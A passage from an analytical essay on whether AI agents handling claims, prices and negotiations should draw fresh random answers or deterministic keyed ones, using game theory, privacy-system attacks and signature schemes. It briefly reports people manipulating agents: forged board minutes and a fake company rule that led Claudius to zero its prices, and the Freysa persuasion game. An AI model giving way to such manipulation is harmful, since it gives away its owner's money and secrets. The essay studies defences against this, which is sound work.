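4. It checks the claim if u is below 0.4 and lets it through otherwise.

If u is 0.37, the agent checks the claim. An employee who withdraws the claim and resubmits it with a politer message gets 0.37 again. Receipt 4472 gets an unrelated number, perhaps 0.81, and goes through.

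Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, sets out what such a function must achieve. To anyone without the key, its outputs must be computationally indistinguishable from those of a function chosen at random. So someone with a full copy of the agent, but not the key, can learn that it checks 40% of claims but not whether it will check receipt 4471. (Customers who can see only the probabilities may trust the agent less, as in the lending example.)

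The owner could instead toss a coin for each new claim and store the result. Every copy of the agent would then need access to the same store, whereas copies that use keyed draws need to share only the key.

The key should stay out of the language model's context window, because people are good at talking agents into revealing secrets. The odds of a check must also be fixed. If the model re-estimates them each time and its estimates vary between 35% and 45%, it will check a claim with u = 0.37 on some attempts and not on others. One claim in ten has a u in that range, and an exploiter can resubmit those claims until the model accepts them without a check.

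### Withdrawing after an unfavourable draw

A keyed draw stops redraws of the same claim, but it doesn't by itself make the result binding. If employees can see the result immediately and withdraw without penalty, an exploiter gains 2 on every padded claim with fresh draws, as before, and an average of 1.2 per padded claim with keyed draws, because 60% of the claims go through and the exploiter withdraws the rest.

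That is an improvement, but padding is still profitable unless the owner also makes the exploiter accept the result, for example by fining people who withdraw padded claims.

### Private information in place of a coin

Once the owner has chosen a key, the agent follows a pure strategy, which assigns one action to every claim. The key serves the same purpose as a poker player's hidden cards. Game theorists have studied such substitutes for coin flips since the 1970s.

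In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, every action a player randomizes between earns the same on average, so the player has no reason to keep to the right odds. The economist John Harsanyi addressed this puzzle in 1973 by proposing that players have small private reasons for preferring one action, which vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose each player in matching pennies slightly prefers heads on half of all days and tails on the others, and the opponent can't tell which. If both follow their preferences, each plays heads half the time and neither can do better. Their choices look random to each other even though neither player randomizes.

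The preferences don't have to be balanced. In the game with two queues, suppose the agent's extra payoff from checking the left queue is equally likely to be anything from −0.3 to 0.7, so it prefers the left queue on 70% of days. Suppose the exploiter also has a private preference for the left queue, between −0.5 and 0.5. In equilibrium the exploiter uses the left queue about 48% of the time, which makes checking it less worthwhile. The agent therefore checks it only when the extra payoff is above about 0.2, which happens on 50.1% of days, almost the same rate as a fair coin.

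Harsanyi proved that in almost every finite game where each player acts once, small enough private fluctuations like these can reproduce any equilibrium as closely as one likes. The result can fail in games with several moves.

An owner needs a stronger result, because the exploiter may not be playing an equilibrium strategy. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983), by Robert Aumann and four co-authors, shows that under fairly weak conditions, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on private information without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff, whatever the other players do.

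The main condition is that even to someone who knows everything the other players know, no single value of the private information has a positive probability. If this fails, some mixed strategies may have no close replacement, according to Hosoya and Yu (2021) in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*. They also extended the theorem to games with infinitely many actions, such as those where players choose a price.

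The opponent may know something about the private information. Suppose Even has a very precise thermometer, while Odd knows the temperature to within a degree. If Even plays heads whenever the temperature is above 20 degrees, Odd can predict the choice on most days. If Even instead plays heads whenever the fourth decimal of the reading is an even digit, Odd's rough knowledge is almost useless.

A pseudorandom function also turns information that an opponent partly knows into output they can't predict. The theorem doesn't strictly cover pseudorandom functions, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could try all of the finitely many keys. Real exploiters can't search 2²⁵⁶ keys, so one key is enough for any practical number of draws.

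### Ways round a keyed draw

An exploiter who can change the standard description gets a new draw. If the description includes the exact amount, a claim for $340.01 counts as different from one for $340. Each version has a 60% chance of going through, so an exploiter who submits three versions has a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

Leaving the amount out causes the opposite problem. An employee can claim $34 for receipt 4471, learn that the agent won't check it, and then "correct" the amount to $340. Rounding amounts to the nearest $50 would limit both tricks but not eliminate them.

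Identities raise the same difficulty. Suppose a shop's agent uses keyed draws to give 5% of customers a large discount. If the description includes the customer's account, someone who keeps opening new ones will need 20 accounts on average to get the discount. If it includes only the product, new accounts don't help, but the first customer to find a discounted product can tell everyone else.

A stolen key is worse than a single leaked draw because the thief can compute every draw in advance, while even a full record of yesterday's coin tosses wouldn't help anyone predict tomorrow's. If the agent with two queues used keyed draws, a thief with the key would cost the owner 2 a day, when the owner should be earning 1.

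The agent also becomes predictable if it faces the same situation repeatedly. If the description is always "choose a queue", the agent checks the same queue every day, and the exploiter needs only one visit to find out which. Adding the date to the description gives each day its own draw, and the exploiter can't change the date. Adding a count of the exploiter's attempts would also vary the draws, but the exploiter could then get redraws by making more attempts.

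### Changing the key

The owner can also change the key at intervals, which limits the damage if someone steals it. But each change gives the exploiter a new draw in every situation.

Suppose a customer wants the 5% discount once, on one product, and can ask repeatedly without penalty. If the key never changes, the chance of getting it is 5%. If the key changes monthly, the customer gets 12 draws a year and a 46% chance of getting it in that time. If the key changes daily, the customer is practically certain to get it within the year.

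If a customer can use a discount repeatedly and checks for it after each key change, they get it on 5% of days in the long run, whether the key changes daily or yearly. A longer interval only spreads those days less evenly.

In a game of outguessing, though, a long interval is expensive. Suppose the agent with two queues keeps the same draw for m days. On the first day the exploiter has to guess, and the owner earns 1 on average. After that the exploiter knows which queue the agent checks, and the owner loses 2 a day. The owner's average daily result is

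[1 − 2(m − 1)] / m = 3/m − 2

which is 1 if the draw changes every day, −0.5 if it changes every second day and −1 if it changes every third. Closing both queues would earn 0, so here even a two-day interval is too long.

If the key changes at midnight, someone who sends the same claim at 11:59 and again at 12:01 gets two draws within two minutes. The agent can prevent this by recording which key was in use when each receipt first arrived, but it then needs some memory after all.

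### Stored noise in Google's browser statistics

Google ran into the problem of repeated draws when it collected statistics from people's browsers. It wanted to count, for example, the browsers whose settings malicious software had hijacked, without learning about any one user.

A survey technique from the 1960s, *randomised response*, does this for a single question. The respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second toss decides the answer. The answer is true 75% of the time, so a "yes" proves little about one person, but researchers can still estimate how many people would truthfully answer "yes".

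The protection disappears if the same person answers repeatedly with new coin tosses. If 75 of one person's 100 answers are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014, *RAPPOR*).

RAPPOR, the system they built, therefore makes the noisy answer once, stores it in the browser and uses it in place of the truth from then on. Sending the same stored answer in every report could allow the browser to be tracked, so RAPPOR adds a second layer of noise to each report. In one set-up, the browser reports a stored 1 as a 1 three-quarters of the time, and a stored 0 as a 1 half the time. Someone who collects enough reports can work out the stored answer, but in this set-up each stored digit matches the truth only 75% of the time.

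The protection weakens when the true value changes in a predictable way. If a browser reported its user's age in days every day, each new value would get a new stored answer, and an observer could combine the answers to find the user's age. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest stopping after a certain number of reports or adding much more noise over time. At the time, RAPPOR was in limited use in Chrome, for users who had agreed to share statistics.

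### The attack on Diffix's sticky noise

Diffix, a system sold by Aircloak, answers questions about databases of personal records, such as how many 37-year-old men live in a postcode. It adds noise to each count. Its designers wanted to allow unlimited questions, so the noise had to be "sticky", meaning that a repeated question gets the same noise. Otherwise, analysts could have averaged the noise away by asking the same question many times.

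Diffix computes one layer of noise for each condition in a question, such as "age = 37", using a keyed draw based on the text of the condition and a secret number. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains that a second layer also depends on exactly which people the question selects. This second layer is meant to stop attackers from comparing two questions that select groups differing by one person.

In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) used that second layer to attack the system. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in a postcode and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have HIV, then how many of those are not 37, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Much of the first layer of noise is the same in both answers and cancels out. If Bob has HIV, both questions select the same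 people, so most of the second layer cancels too. If he doesn't, the second layer remains and the result is much noisier.

One comparison isn't enough to measure how noisy the result is, so the attacker repeats it with extra conditions that don't change which people match, such as "age ≥ 15" in a question that already specifies "age = 23", or "age ≠ 15" in a database of adults. Diffix adds new noise for each extra condition. Bob has HIV if the difference between the two answers hardly changes from one version to the next, and doesn't if it fluctuates.

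In tests on four datasets, this attack correctly inferred a secret for between 87% and 97% of people, using a median of 304 questions per person. A version designed to ask fewer questions never needed more than 32. It attempted an inference for only 55% of people, but 92% of those inferences were correct.

Diffix's designers dismissed an earlier version of the attack as impractical because real datasets rarely met its assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the version above, which checks whether its assumptions hold. Filtering out redundant conditions would be slow and could reveal information. If Diffix always removed "age ≠ 15", for instance, an analyst could infer that the database contained no 15-year-olds. Gadotti and colleagues recommend watching for suspicious series of questions, charging for each question and allowing fewer kinds of condition.

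The attackers only needed many ways to ask the same question, and could do without the secret number. People can reword a question in far more ways in ordinary language than in a database query, so an agent's standard description probably needs to be much narrower than the requests it receives.

### Digital signatures

Digital signatures show a case where designers removed fresh randomness and later put some back. A signature is a value computed from a message and a private key, which anyone can check with a matching public key. In two widely used schemes, DSA and ECDSA, the signer also needs a secret random number k for each message. Part of the signature is

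s = (h + xr) / k

where h is a digest of the message, x is the private key and r is a published number computed from k. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) If the signer uses the same k for two messages, r is the same in both, and an attacker can subtract one equation from the other to get

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

and then solve for the private key.

This could happen by accident. Cisco's *FIPS and Deterministic ECDSA* discusses virtual machines that start from identical states and so may generate the same "random" numbers. Smartcards often lack a good source of randomness, and automatic tests can't reliably determine whether a source is good enough.

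Pornin's 2013 specification solves this by computing k from the message and the private key with a pseudorandom function. Different messages get unrelated values of k, and signing the same message again always produces the same signature, which gives an attacker nothing new.

But determinism made another kind of attack easier, as *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025) explains. Suppose an attacker makes a device sign the same message twice and disturbs its circuits the second time. If the disturbance changes h but not k, and the attacker can work out the new h, the two signatures reveal the private key as before. The attacker doesn't always need to hold the device. An earlier draft from the IRTF, an internet research body, cites RowHammer, which can change bits in parts of a computer's memory that the attacker shouldn't be able to reach.

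*Hedged* signatures combine the private key, the message and fresh randomness. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) makes them the default in a new scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It permits deterministic signing on devices with no source of fresh randomness, but notes that even a weak source may be better than none. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft, states that there is no reason to prefer the deterministic version. If the random number generator fails and produces only zeros, a hedged signature is the same as a deterministic one. Some engineers object to banning deterministic signing, because nobody has shown a concrete attack on ordinary web connections that fresh randomness would stop. eShard's *Hedged Dilithium Dis-Faulting* reviews 2024 research that found ways to attack even hedged signatures by disturbing the device.

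Agents' owners can't simply copy this solution. An attacker gains nothing from a second valid signature on the same message, but a second answer to a refund request may get them the refund. If an owner adds fresh randomness to that decision, attackers can again profit by repeating the request.

### The absent-minded driver

Stored draws can also do worse than fresh ones when there is no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the example of a driver whose route home has two identical intersections. Leaving the road at the first earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. The driver can't tell the intersections apart and doesn't remember passing the first.

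A driver who always exits leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. A driver who never exits gets 1. Now suppose the driver makes a new random choice at each intersection, continuing with probability p. The average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p = 2/3, as LessWrong's *Absentminded driver* page works out. The driver then earns 4/3 on average.

If the driver draws once and reuses the result, they either exit at the first intersection or drive past both, so they can never exit at the second. Their average payoff is p, which can't exceed 1. With p = 2/3, this is half the average payoff from fresh draws. A keyed draw has the same flaw, because both intersections have the same description.

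Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example showed an inconsistency between planning and acting. Suppose the driver plans never to exit. When the driver reaches an intersection, they think it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for continuing. But a driver who reasons this way exits at the first intersection and gets 0.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. The driver at one intersection controls only the choice made there and has to take the choice at the other as given. With p = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so a driver at an intersection has a 3/5 probability of being at the first. Exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an average of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing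 is worth an average of 2 at the first and 1 at the second, for an overall average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Because the two averages are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

This need for randomness arises only when a player can face the same situation twice without knowing it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that in any other single-player game, some pure strategy is optimal, even if the player forgets other things.

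Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that copies of an AI agent can easily be in the driver's position. They describe a program that recommends content on many people's phones and can't contact its developer during the day. The developer wants to learn what people like. If every copy follows the same pure strategy, every user sees the same content and the developer learns very little.

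Keyed draws would work here if the description included each phone's serial number, because each phone would then get its own draw and keep it. The driver's two intersections have no such identifier, so the driver needs a fresh draw at each one.

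## Which failure costs less?

We can compare the two failures using invented numbers, then replace some with real ones. Suppose 1% of an agent's answers are exploitable and each query costs the exploiter $0.05. Call each successful use of a bad answer a theft. If the agent draws a new random answer for every query, a theft takes 100 queries on average and costs the exploiter $5.

If the agent gives pinned answers, the exploiter has to vary the request to find a bad answer, which still takes about 100 queries. But that request then works every time. An exploiter who uses it for 100 thefts needs 199 queries in total, so each theft costs about $0.10.

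When a theft is worth $3, an exploiter who is after money has reason to attack an agent that pins its answers, but not one that draws a fresh answer each time. If the theft is worth less than 10 cents, neither agent is worth attacking, and if it is worth more than $5, both are.

The cost of a theft changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cost per theft, fresh draws | Cost per theft, pinned answers |
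|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| The owner fixes each bad answer after 5 thefts | $5.00 | $1.04 |
| Only 0.1% of answers are exploitable | $50.00 | $0.55 |
| A query costs $0.0035 | $0.35 | $0.007 |
| All the errors come from 2% of requests, which go wrong half the time | $0.15 | $0.10 |

Fresh draws lose nearly all their advantage if the errors are concentrated in a few requests. The exploiter's first success reveals one of those requests, and each later theft takes only two queries on average. Since real agents' error rates vary a lot between requests, the $5 figure is probably too high for many of them.

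The calculation also assumes that exploiters want to make a profit. The reporter who spent hours persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine must have had another motive.

### What does asking really cost?

Suppose a request and the agent's instructions total 2,000 tokens and the reply is 300 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the exchange costs 2.8 cents. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and reply instead of 300, the exchange costs 9.6 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the small Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5, so the 300-token exchange would cost about a third of a cent.

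Five cents is therefore a reasonable price for a query to a strong model, but when the query goes to a shop's own chatbot, the shop pays for it. An exploiter who has Haiku write the requests might spend only a third of a cent on each. A theft from the fresh-draw agent then costs the exploiter about 35 cents, far less than a $3 prize.

Repeated queries can be even cheaper. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens, instead of $8, for text that Fable 5.2 can reread from a cache. It also halves the price of many models for customers who submit requests in batches, which would suit someone rehearsing an exploit on their own account.

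An owner can make callers pay. A tutorial from Avalanche, a blockchain network, shows how to build a chat agent that charges by the token. A message typically costs 1 to 5 cents, and the caller authorises up to 50 cents in advance. Honest callers pay too, but 5 cents is small compared with a refund or a purchase.

Freysa, a game from November 2024, charged much more. Players paid to message an AI agent that controlled a prize fund, and the first to persuade it to hand over the money won. The fee started at $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message, and 70% of each fee went into the fund, which started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 people sent 482 messages. By then the prize had reached $47,316 and the fee $449, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

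At the start, a message was worth buying for anyone who thought it had more than a 0.33% chance of winning. By the end, this threshold had risen to 0.95% because the fee had grown faster than the prize. Players paid about $53,000 in total when calculated from the fee rule, or about $63,000 when calculated from the prize. They paid in a cryptocurrency whose dollar price may have changed during the game. By either estimate, the players together paid more than the winner received.

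So a fee can protect an owner even if somebody eventually beats the agent, as long as the fees from failed attempts cover the loss from the successful one. But few shops could charge customers hundreds of dollars per question.

### How much is there to steal?

An exploiter's gain in a small market can easily fall between 10 cents and $5. Better haggling brought gains of that size in the flea market that Anthropic ran for its employees. On average, sellers whose agents ran on the stronger of two models got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers whose agents ran on it paid $2.45 less. Stealing a typical item outright would be worth more than $5, since the median price was $12 and the mean about $20.

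Nobody in that market was trying to exploit the agents. However, someone who learned an agent's habits and gained a similar amount per deal could profit from a reusable flaw but not from one that cost them $5 each time.

### A finite stock and a continuing flow

So far we have mostly assumed that the owner does nothing about the thefts. Suppose instead that the owner fixes each bad answer after five thefts. If 10 of the agent's 1,000 pinned answers are bad, the total loss is 50 thefts, however long the agent runs.

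An agent that makes fresh draws suffers one theft per 100 queries indefinitely, but it does better at first. An exploiter who checks all 1,000 pinned answers and reuses each bad one until the owner fixes it needs 1,040 queries to commit the 50 thefts. The same number of queries to the fresh-draw agent would produce only about 10. The fresh-draw agent's losses reach 50 thefts after 5,000 queries and 1,000 after 100,000.

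This comparison matters when a theft is worth more than it costs the exploiter, as it would be at $20. If a theft were worth only $3, exploiters would leave the fresh-draw agent alone but still steal from the pinned one 50 times, which would cost its owner $150.

The best argument for pinning is that the owner can find the bad answers before exploiters do. Generating 1,000 answers at 5 cents each costs $50, and one person can read them all in about 17 hours at a minute each. If that person catches eight of the ten bad answers, the eventual loss falls from 50 thefts to 10.

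An owner who read 1,000 answers from the fresh-draw agent would also find about ten bad ones. Correcting those wouldn't prevent later errors, since the next 1,000 answers will contain about ten more. The owner has to find what causes the errors and make errors less frequent.

Pinned errors may also be easier to notice in use, because the same wrong answer appears repeatedly in the records. An owner who never checks the records gets none of these benefits. If a flaw isn't repaired, an exploiter who has found it succeeds on nearly every query to the pinned agent, compared with one in 100 for fresh draws.

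### How the stock refills

A shop keeps adding products, so its agent regularly needs new answers. If 1% of them are bad and the owner fixes each bad one after five thefts, then on average every new pinned answer adds 0.05 thefts and every query to the fresh-draw agent adds 0.01. Pinning therefore leads to fewer thefts only if exploiters would make more than five queries for each new answer. This threshold is the same for any error rate, because the rate cancels out of the comparison.

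If the shop adds 20 products a day and pins one answer for each, it suffers one theft a day indefinitely. Drawing a fresh answer for each query leads to just as many thefts if exploiters send 100 queries a day, and fewer if they send less than that.

If the agent stores its replies by exact wording, exploiters can also get new bad answers by rewording their requests. The thefts then never run out, and because each bad answer works five times, they happen almost five times as fast as they would if the agent drew a fresh answer for every request.

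Slow detection is just as damaging. If the owner notices each flaw only after 500 thefts, the ten bad answers allow 5,000 thefts, which the fresh-draw agent wouldn't reach until its 500,000th query. A patient exploiter can also avoid detection. If five thefts from one flaw within a month would alert the owner, the exploiter can take four a month from each of the ten flaws, or 40 a month for as long as the agent runs.

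### Repairs in practice

The newsroom shop gives a rough idea of how long repairs take and how well they work. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the new model and its AI manager arrived about a week after the trial began. The forged board minutes defeated both before the three-week trial ended.

The shop also shows how an agent that samples its replies can still have a reusable flaw. Once Claudius had accepted the fake company rule and set every price to zero, everyone else got the same prices without Claudius sampling a new reply.

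Fixing one kind of giveaway can lead to others. Anthropic found that the AI manager that had cut discounts in its offices also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Each refund or credit gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount usually gives up only part of it. Staff got tired of pushing for discounts and tried other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. An agent that will discuss anything doesn't have a fixed list of 1,000 answers that its owner can correct.

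One of the most effective changes Anthropic made was to have Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. This tended to raise prices and lengthen waits, but it made the quotes more realistic. A check like this helps whether or not the owner makes the agent's answers deterministic, because fewer of them are wrong.

### Losses without exploiters

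Other problems have cost more than exploiters in the shops that agents have run so far. Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to open a store in San Francisco. Five months later, $60,000 remained and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers and little worth buying.

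Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the company's café in Stockholm spent more than $16,000 in about a month and took $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending may have been set-up costs, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee suspected that it was forgetting earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

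Agents can also bargain badly with customers who aren't trying to exploit them. In *PrefBench* (2026), a simulation of 7,500 price negotiations, three language models each made a deal more than 99% of the time, usually straight away. Two of them earned less on average than a program that mostly made random offers, even though they closed more deals.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that every model it tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made the advantage of replying quickly 10 to 30 times as large as the advantage of making a good offer. A seller can exploit this bias by answering first. Randomly sampling the buyer's answers won't protect it if nearly every sample has the same bias, and making the answers deterministic would make the bias permanent. Waiting for several proposals and shuffling them might help.

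### The one-third threshold

The sums are different when an exploiter profits by outguessing the agent. In the claims game with two queues, the coin toss between A and B earns the owner 1 a day on average if the draw is binding and hidden, but loses 2 against unlimited free redraws. Safe, which closes both queues, earns 0. If the chance of facing unlimited free redraws is r, the coin toss earns

(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−2) = 1 − 3r

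on average, which beats Safe only if r is below one third.

Playing Safe on some days and tossing the coin on others is never the owner's best policy. If the agent plays A and B with probability q each, it earns 2q when draws are binding, but an exploiter with unlimited redraws can still keep redrawing until the bad draw comes up, and the owner loses 2. The owner does best to toss the coin every day if r is below a third and to play Safe every day if r is above a third.

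In general, if V is the value of the game, S is what the best pinned action guarantees and W is the worst outcome in the mix, the owner should randomise when r is below

(V − S) / (V − W)

Suppose closing both queues annoys honest employees and the owner loses 1 a day as a result. S is then −1, and the threshold rises to two thirds. If Safe earned 0.5 instead, the threshold would fall to one sixth.

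An owner who estimates r from the share of places that allow redraws may set it far too low. If one office in ten lets people withdraw and resubmit claims freely, an exploiter who knows which office it is will send every padded claim there, so r for padded claims is close to 100% rather than 10%.

### When there is no safe action

Now suppose the law requires the firm to keep both queues open. If the agent always plays A or always plays B, the owner loses 2 a day to an exploiter who knows this. The coin toss can't do worse than that, even with unlimited free redraws, and it earns 1 when draws are binding. So randomising is never worse for the owner than a fixed choice, whatever r is.

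This is the strongest case for a mixed strategy, and it fits many guards and inspectors, who can't protect a building by closing it or check every shipment. But it requires the worst outcomes of A and B to be equally bad. Suppose a padded claim that slips through the left queue costs 5 instead of 2. Always checking the left queue then limits the loss to 2. If the owner tosses a coin instead, an exploiter with free redraws can use the left queue and wait for B, which raises the loss to 5. Randomising is again worthwhile only if redraws are rare enough.

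### Binding quotes

Instead of choosing between the two failures, an owner can try to change the terms on which people make requests to the agent. Several companies are building systems in which shopping agents exchange signed offers. In one of them, PayPal says, the merchant signs the cart to guarantee that it will fulfil the order, and the user signs to approve it. According to AP2, the payment standard behind the system, the merchant can't later deny having made the offer. UCP (2026), a related shopping standard, requires the buyer's signature to cover the merchant's signed offer, including the price, so a customer can't alter the price afterwards and claim that the agent agreed to it.

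These signatures don't bind an exploiter to the draw, because the buyer sees the price before signing. Someone could collect 100 signed carts from the pricing agent and approve only the cheapest. The signatures might even hurt the owner by making it harder to cancel a sale after the agent had quoted $1 for a $10 item.

To stop redraws, the agent also has to remember the quote and repeat it to the same customer until it expires. If quotes last a day, the customer gets one draw a day. This requires the owner to recognise returning customers, which is difficult if anyone can open a new account.

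### Deposits

If the pricing agent takes a deposit of d dollars for each quote and refunds it only when the caller trades at that price, discarding a quote costs the caller d dollars. Someone who intends to buy then accepts any quote up to 9 + 2√d dollars, the same cut-off as when each query cost d dollars. With a $1 deposit, the cut-off is $11, so they accept the first quote, whatever it is, and pay $10 on average.

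A caller who can choose whether to buy or sell will accept the first quote if the deposit is 50 cents or more. They still make 50 cents on it, because a deposit doesn't prevent errors in the first draw. The deposit also penalises an honest customer who asks for a price and decides not to buy.

Asking for full payment in advance is simpler when the customer has already agreed to the price. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links so it could collect the money before ordering an item. This protected it from customers who asked for something and then didn't pay, but not from those who talked it into a low price.

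### Retry limits

Retry limits work much better with fresh draws than with pinned answers. Suppose each account gets three requests, a new account costs the exploiter $1, and each request costs 5 cents. If 1% of draws are exploitable, three requests cost $1.15 and succeed about 3% of the time. A theft then costs the exploiter about $39 on average, compared with $5 without the limit.

The exploiter would pay a similar amount to find one bad pinned answer. After that, every $1.15 spent on a new account buys three thefts, at 38 cents each. If the exploiter posts the request online, other people can use it without paying for the search. If the owner allowed only one refund per account, each theft would cost $1.05, still well below $3.

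In the claims game, even a loose limit on draws can be useful. If the exploiter gets only two draws, the owner loses 0.5 instead of 2, and the coin toss beats Safe as long as r is below two thirds. With three draws, the threshold falls to 44%. These limits fail if the exploiter can resubmit the claim under another name.

A limit on the length of a conversation would have ended the Soviet vending machine story early, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the colleague with the fake company rule. An owner can also limit how much an exploiter can gain. In the second phase of the newsroom trial, Claudius could make individual orders of up to $80 by itself, which wasn't enough to buy another PlayStation.

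### Remembered offers

An agent can also stick to its own earlier offers within a negotiation. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) tested this in simulated bargaining between a freight broker and the carriers who haul its loads. The broker wants to pay as little as possible, and the two sides have ten rounds to agree.

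The broker's offers come from a formula. In the simplest version, they start at the lowest plausible rate and rise in equal steps to a target. If the lowest rate is $1,800 and the target is $2,100, the broker offers $1,950 in round five. Suppose market prices then fall and the target drops to $2,000. Recalculating from scratch would give $1,920 in round six, less than the broker has already offered. Instead, the broker moves to the first offer on the new schedule that is at least $1,950, which is $1,960, and continues from there. If the new target is below $1,950, the offer stays at $1,950.

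Nguyen and colleagues compared this formula with a language model that chose its own offers. The model had 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no instruction to stand by earlier offers. It went back on them an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, while the formula never did.

In negotiations that ended in a deal, the formula saved 69% of the gap between the highest and lowest acceptable rates, and the model saved 64%. The model made deals in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a failed negotiation counts as saving nothing, the model saved about 45% of the gap and the formula about 44%.

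The formula also doesn't take the carrier's messages as input, so persuasion can't change its offers, which a language model only puts into words. This is probably the best argument for pinning in a negotiation. But the formula reached a deal with the most stubborn carriers only 4.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the model.

Keeping to old offers loses some deals. In a larger test, the formula had to hold an offer above its new target in 3.2% of negotiations, and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall. Part of that difference may come from the fall in the target. Nearly all these cases were in negotiations where the gap between the acceptable rates was small.

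None of the carriers studied the formula to exploit it, but one type used a tactic suited to a broker whose offers never fall. These carriers conceded very little for seven rounds and then conceded quickly. They always got a deal, and the broker saved 67% of the gap, compared with 81% against carriers who conceded steadily. Waiting worked even better against a broker that mostly copied the carrier's concessions, and that broker saved 61%. A carrier who knew the formula could calculate how long to wait.
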